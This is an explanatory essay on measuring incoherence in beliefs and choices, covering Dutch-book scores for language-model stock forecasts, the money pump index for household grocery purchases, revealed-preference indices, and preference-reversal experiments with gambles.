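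Limiting the total stake shows how badly a person's worst-fitting opinions conflict, but it has the drawback that other inconsistencies don't count. If the fan has equally incoherent quotients for a second match, the bookie can split the dollar between the matches or stake it all on one, but still makes only 3.3 cents. If the bookie may stake up to $1 on each proposition, the guaranteed profit is 10 cents for one match and 20 cents for two. This version corresponds to a distance that adds up the differences across propositions. Julia Staffel argued in 2015 that a measure should capture how incoherent a person is overall, and this version is better for that purpose.

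### Incoherence in language-model forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar used their measure to test the probabilities that 15 language models gave for stock returns. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 events in all. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

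One particularly incoherent set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bookie can buy bets on the small fall and the small rise and sell a bet on the combined range, with a stake of a third of a dollar on each. The bookie pays about 26.1 cents and receives about 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bookie makes a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

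Average scores ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. On average, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the whole set coherent. Rounding cannot explain even the lowest score, because rounding answers to four decimal places produces at most 0.005 cents of profit per dollar.

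More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But the models' coherence scores differed by a factor of about 100, while the average squared errors of their forecasts differed by only about 10%.

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks raised its incoherence score by about 0.24 cents per dollar, which is more than its total score in the basic test. Irrelevant remarks from the user also raised the score, in some cases tenfold. It rose when the user mentioned having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%, and it rose most when the user expressed optimism or offered an uninformed guess of 70%.

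When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation is not the main reason its answers were incoherent when the questions were asked separately.

It is hard to say which of these answers, if any, expresses the model's credence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that they measure the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. A low score means that some coherent set of probabilities is close to all the answers, and a high score means that none is. A model with a high score may still have stable credences about simpler matters.

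Incoherence is also different from inaccuracy. Someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent but wrong. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes incoherent forecasts in which each stated probability matches the actual frequency. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always knows whether it will rain but gives "it will not rain" a probability of 0.5 every day. It always rains when the forecaster is certain of rain, and half of all days are dry, so the probabilities match the frequencies. But each day the two probabilities add up to either 0.5 or 1.5, so a bookie can guarantee a profit of 25 cents per dollar staked.

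A similar measure exists for agents who plan to depart from conditionalization. Let D be the largest gap, over the events in question, between an agent's present credence and the average credence they expect to have after updating. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) prove that if the agent must always be able to cover the bets they have sold, a bookie can be sure of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth. The fan who distrusts good news about the striker expects their credence in a win to fall by 0.05 on average, so the bookie can be sure of taking just under 4.8% of the fan's money.

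Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they receive new evidence, but come much closer to following it when they can reason at length and run code. An artificial agent's coherence may therefore depend on its tools as well as the underlying model.

### Measuring inconsistent purchases

Economists usually infer people's preferences from records of what they bought. If someone bought one basket of goods when another cost the same or less, economists infer that the person ranks the first at least as high as the second. If the second basket cost less, they infer a strict preference, because the person could have bought it and had money left over. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function which always favours more goods can explain a set of purchases exactly when these inferred preferences contain no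 cycle that includes a strict preference.

Afriat's theorem gives only a yes or no answer. To measure how serious a violation is, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed the money pump index, which is the sum a trader could extract from a cycle of purchases, divided by what the shopper spent on them.

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which a shopper buys basket 1 in week 1, basket 2 in week 2 and basket 3 in week 3. The table shows what each basket would have cost each week.

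| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 prices | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| Week 2 prices | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
| Week 3 prices | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper paid $11 for basket 1, although basket 2 cost only $8. In week 2 they paid $9 for basket 2, although basket 1 cost only $7. A trader could buy basket 2 at week 1 prices and basket 1 at week 2 prices for $15 in total, and sell both to the shopper for the $20 the shopper actually paid. The profit is $5 of the $20 spent, so the index for this cycle is 25%. No real trader could do this, because basket 1 would have to go back in time from week 2 to week 1, but the profit measures how strongly the two purchases conflict.

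| Cycle | Trader's profit | Shopper's spending | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baskets 1 and 2 | $3 + $2 = $5 | $20 | 25% |
| Baskets 2 and 3 | $1 + $2 = $3 | $24 | 12.5% |
| Baskets 1, 2 and 3 | $3 + $1 + $3 = $7 | $35 | 20% |

The shopper's average is about 19.2%. Baskets 1 and 3 alone do not form a cycle, because basket 3 would have cost $15 in week 1, when the shopper spent only $11.

In 1985, M. Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed a different measure, the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. If we leave out the purchase of basket 2, no cycle remains, so two of the three purchases are consistent and the measure is two thirds.

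Afriat's own index measures how much wasted spending we have to tolerate before the cycles disappear. Suppose we infer a preference for the purchased basket only when the alternative cost less than a certain fraction of what the shopper spent. In this example, the cycles disappear once that fraction is below 7/9, so Afriat's index is about 78%.

These measures can rank people's incoherence differently. A person who makes one very expensive mistake in 100 purchases has a Houtman-Maks index of 99%, while someone who makes many trivial mistakes has a lower one. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) compares several indices for 2,500 American households that bought soda and other drinks. Afriat's index and a refinement by Hal Varian, both of which measure wasted spending, had a rank correlation of 0.92. The Houtman-Maks index had correlations of only 0.4 and 0.6 with them.

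The largest consistent set of choices also doesn't identify the person's real preferences, because there can be more than one such set. If the shopper had bought only baskets 1 and 2, leaving out either purchase would remove the cycle, and the index would be one half either way. Savage faced the same difficulty with his three cyclic preferences.

### What household purchases show

Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in an American city from 1991 to 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 periods of four weeks. In total, 396 of the households made purchases that formed a cycle, but most of the conflicts were small. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food spending of $213.

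They examined only cycles of up to four purchases because 26 periods allow more than 10²⁵ possible cycles. Kader sampled from cycles of every length and found almost the same average, 6.07% compared with 6.10%. Half of the households with violations had an index between about 3.5% and 8%, and the highest index was 28%.

Part of this inconsistency may come from errors in the data. The records contain shelf prices, but about 14% of transactions were at other prices, mainly because shoppers used coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that errors of this size could account for every violation, so they could not reject consistency for the households. Their test, which rejects too rarely, rejected consistency for about 5% of the violations only after they reduced the assumed errors to a fifth of that size.

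A cycle may also come from a change in taste. Someone who maximises different utility functions in different months can have a positive index, even if their preferences are coherent at every moment. Echenique and colleagues looked for seasonal changes, particularly in ice cream purchases, and found none. This makes changing tastes a less likely explanation, but does not rule out non-seasonal changes.

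Another possibility is a preferential gap, which the index cannot detect. Someone who cannot rank two baskets may buy the first in one month and the second in another, even when the other basket is slightly cheaper each time. The index counts this as a conflict between strict preferences, but the person, like the owner of the Fabergé egg, may not have acted against any preference.

Consistency is not strong evidence of stable preferences. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided real households' budgets among goods at random. These simulated households had no preferences, yet only three or four of the 494 violated consistency, far fewer than among the real households.

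Random choices score differently on different budgets, so a consistency score is informative only when compared with what random choices would score on the same budgets. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, simulated shoppers who always spent the same amount while prices varied, which makes conflicts easier to detect. With 200 random choices between two goods, the largest consistent set contained about 52% of the choices on average, and with five goods it contained about 41%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't show that half of a person's choices express stable preferences. They also simulated shoppers whose spending varied slightly around a fixed pattern, who averaged between 95% and almost 100% with 200 choices.

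If coherence were a general trait, people who shop consistently should also choose consistently in other settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They compared each person's meat and vegetable purchases over two years with 22 choices the person made in an experiment. In each choice, the person divided 100 tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out.

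Consistency in the supermarket did not correlate with consistency in the experiment, whichever index the researchers used. In a second experiment with 302 customers, consistency correlated moderately across choices about risk, food and sharing money with others. Within the supermarket, the correlations between types of food and between periods were generally low. This suggests that an index measures how coherent someone is in a particular kind of choice, and provides little information about how much stable preference the person has in general.

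### Preference reversals

Experiments can test incoherence more directly by asking people about the same options in different ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of gambles and later to state the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Each pair contained a likely win and a long shot with about the same expected value:

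| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

Many students chose the likely win but asked a higher price for the long shot, a pattern known as preference reversal. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did this every time they chose the likely win. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but asking more for the likely win, was much rarer.

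If the prices express indifference, a reversal violates transitivity. Suppose someone prefers the likely win to the long shot but prices the likely win at $4 and the long shot at $5. Then

long shot ∼ $5 ≻ $4 ∼ likely win ≻ long shot.

An experimenter can sell this person the long shot for $5, swap it for the likely win, and buy the likely win back for $4. The person ends up with no gamble and $1 less.

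The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that students in the first experiment had been careless because the gambles were imaginary. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with and without real money, hoping to show that the effect did not matter for economics. People who chose the likely win asked more for the long shot 56% of the time without real money and 70% of the time with it. People who chose the long shot made the opposite reversal, asking more for the likely win, only 11% of the time without real money and 13% with it. If people had answered at random, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common.

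Even a systematic reversal doesn't prove that someone's preferences are cyclic. Grether and Plott used a procedure meant to make stating one's true price the best strategy, but Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in the 1980s that it does so only for people whose preferences satisfy independence. Someone with transitive preferences that violate independence could therefore give the same answers.

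In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tried to separate the explanations by adding a cash option between the person's two prices, such as $4.50 in the example above. A person whose choices are cyclic will choose the long shot over $4.50, $4.50 over the likely win, and the likely win over the long shot. A person who has merely overpriced the long shot will choose $4.50 over it, despite having asked for $5. About 10% of the reversals they examined involved cyclic choices, and about two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

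So most people who reversed had a consistent ranking of the two gambles and the cash when they chose between them directly, but their prices did not fit that ranking. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reproduced the usual pattern in 2016 and found that it became much weaker when people ranked the gambles instead of pricing them. If preferences are dispositions to rank options when comparing them, as Gustafsson holds, then many reversals are mistakes in translating a preference into money. Someone who thinks prices express preferences just as well as choices do will instead conclude that these people have no settled ranking of the two gambles.

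A few experimenters have run the money pump. In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien traded with people on the basis of their stated prices and choices. The preference reversals became smaller in dollar terms, but not less frequent. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported that a few rounds of losing trades eliminated most reversals.

Chu and Chu's results support Grace's suggestion that losses pressure agents to become more coherent, at least when the losses are immediate and easy to notice. But the results don't show that the participants had a stable preference all along. Some may have discovered that they had asked too much for the long shot, while others may only have learned which answers cost them money. An experimenter would have to test the same people later, with different gambles and nobody trying to exploit them, to tell these two explanations apart.

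The high rates of reversal also come from gambles that the experimenters designed to be almost equally attractive. People who reverse their preference between a likely $4 and an unlikely $16 would still choose $16 for certain over either gamble, so the rates do not measure what share of anyone's preferences is unstable. Tversky's 1969 experiment has a similar limitation.
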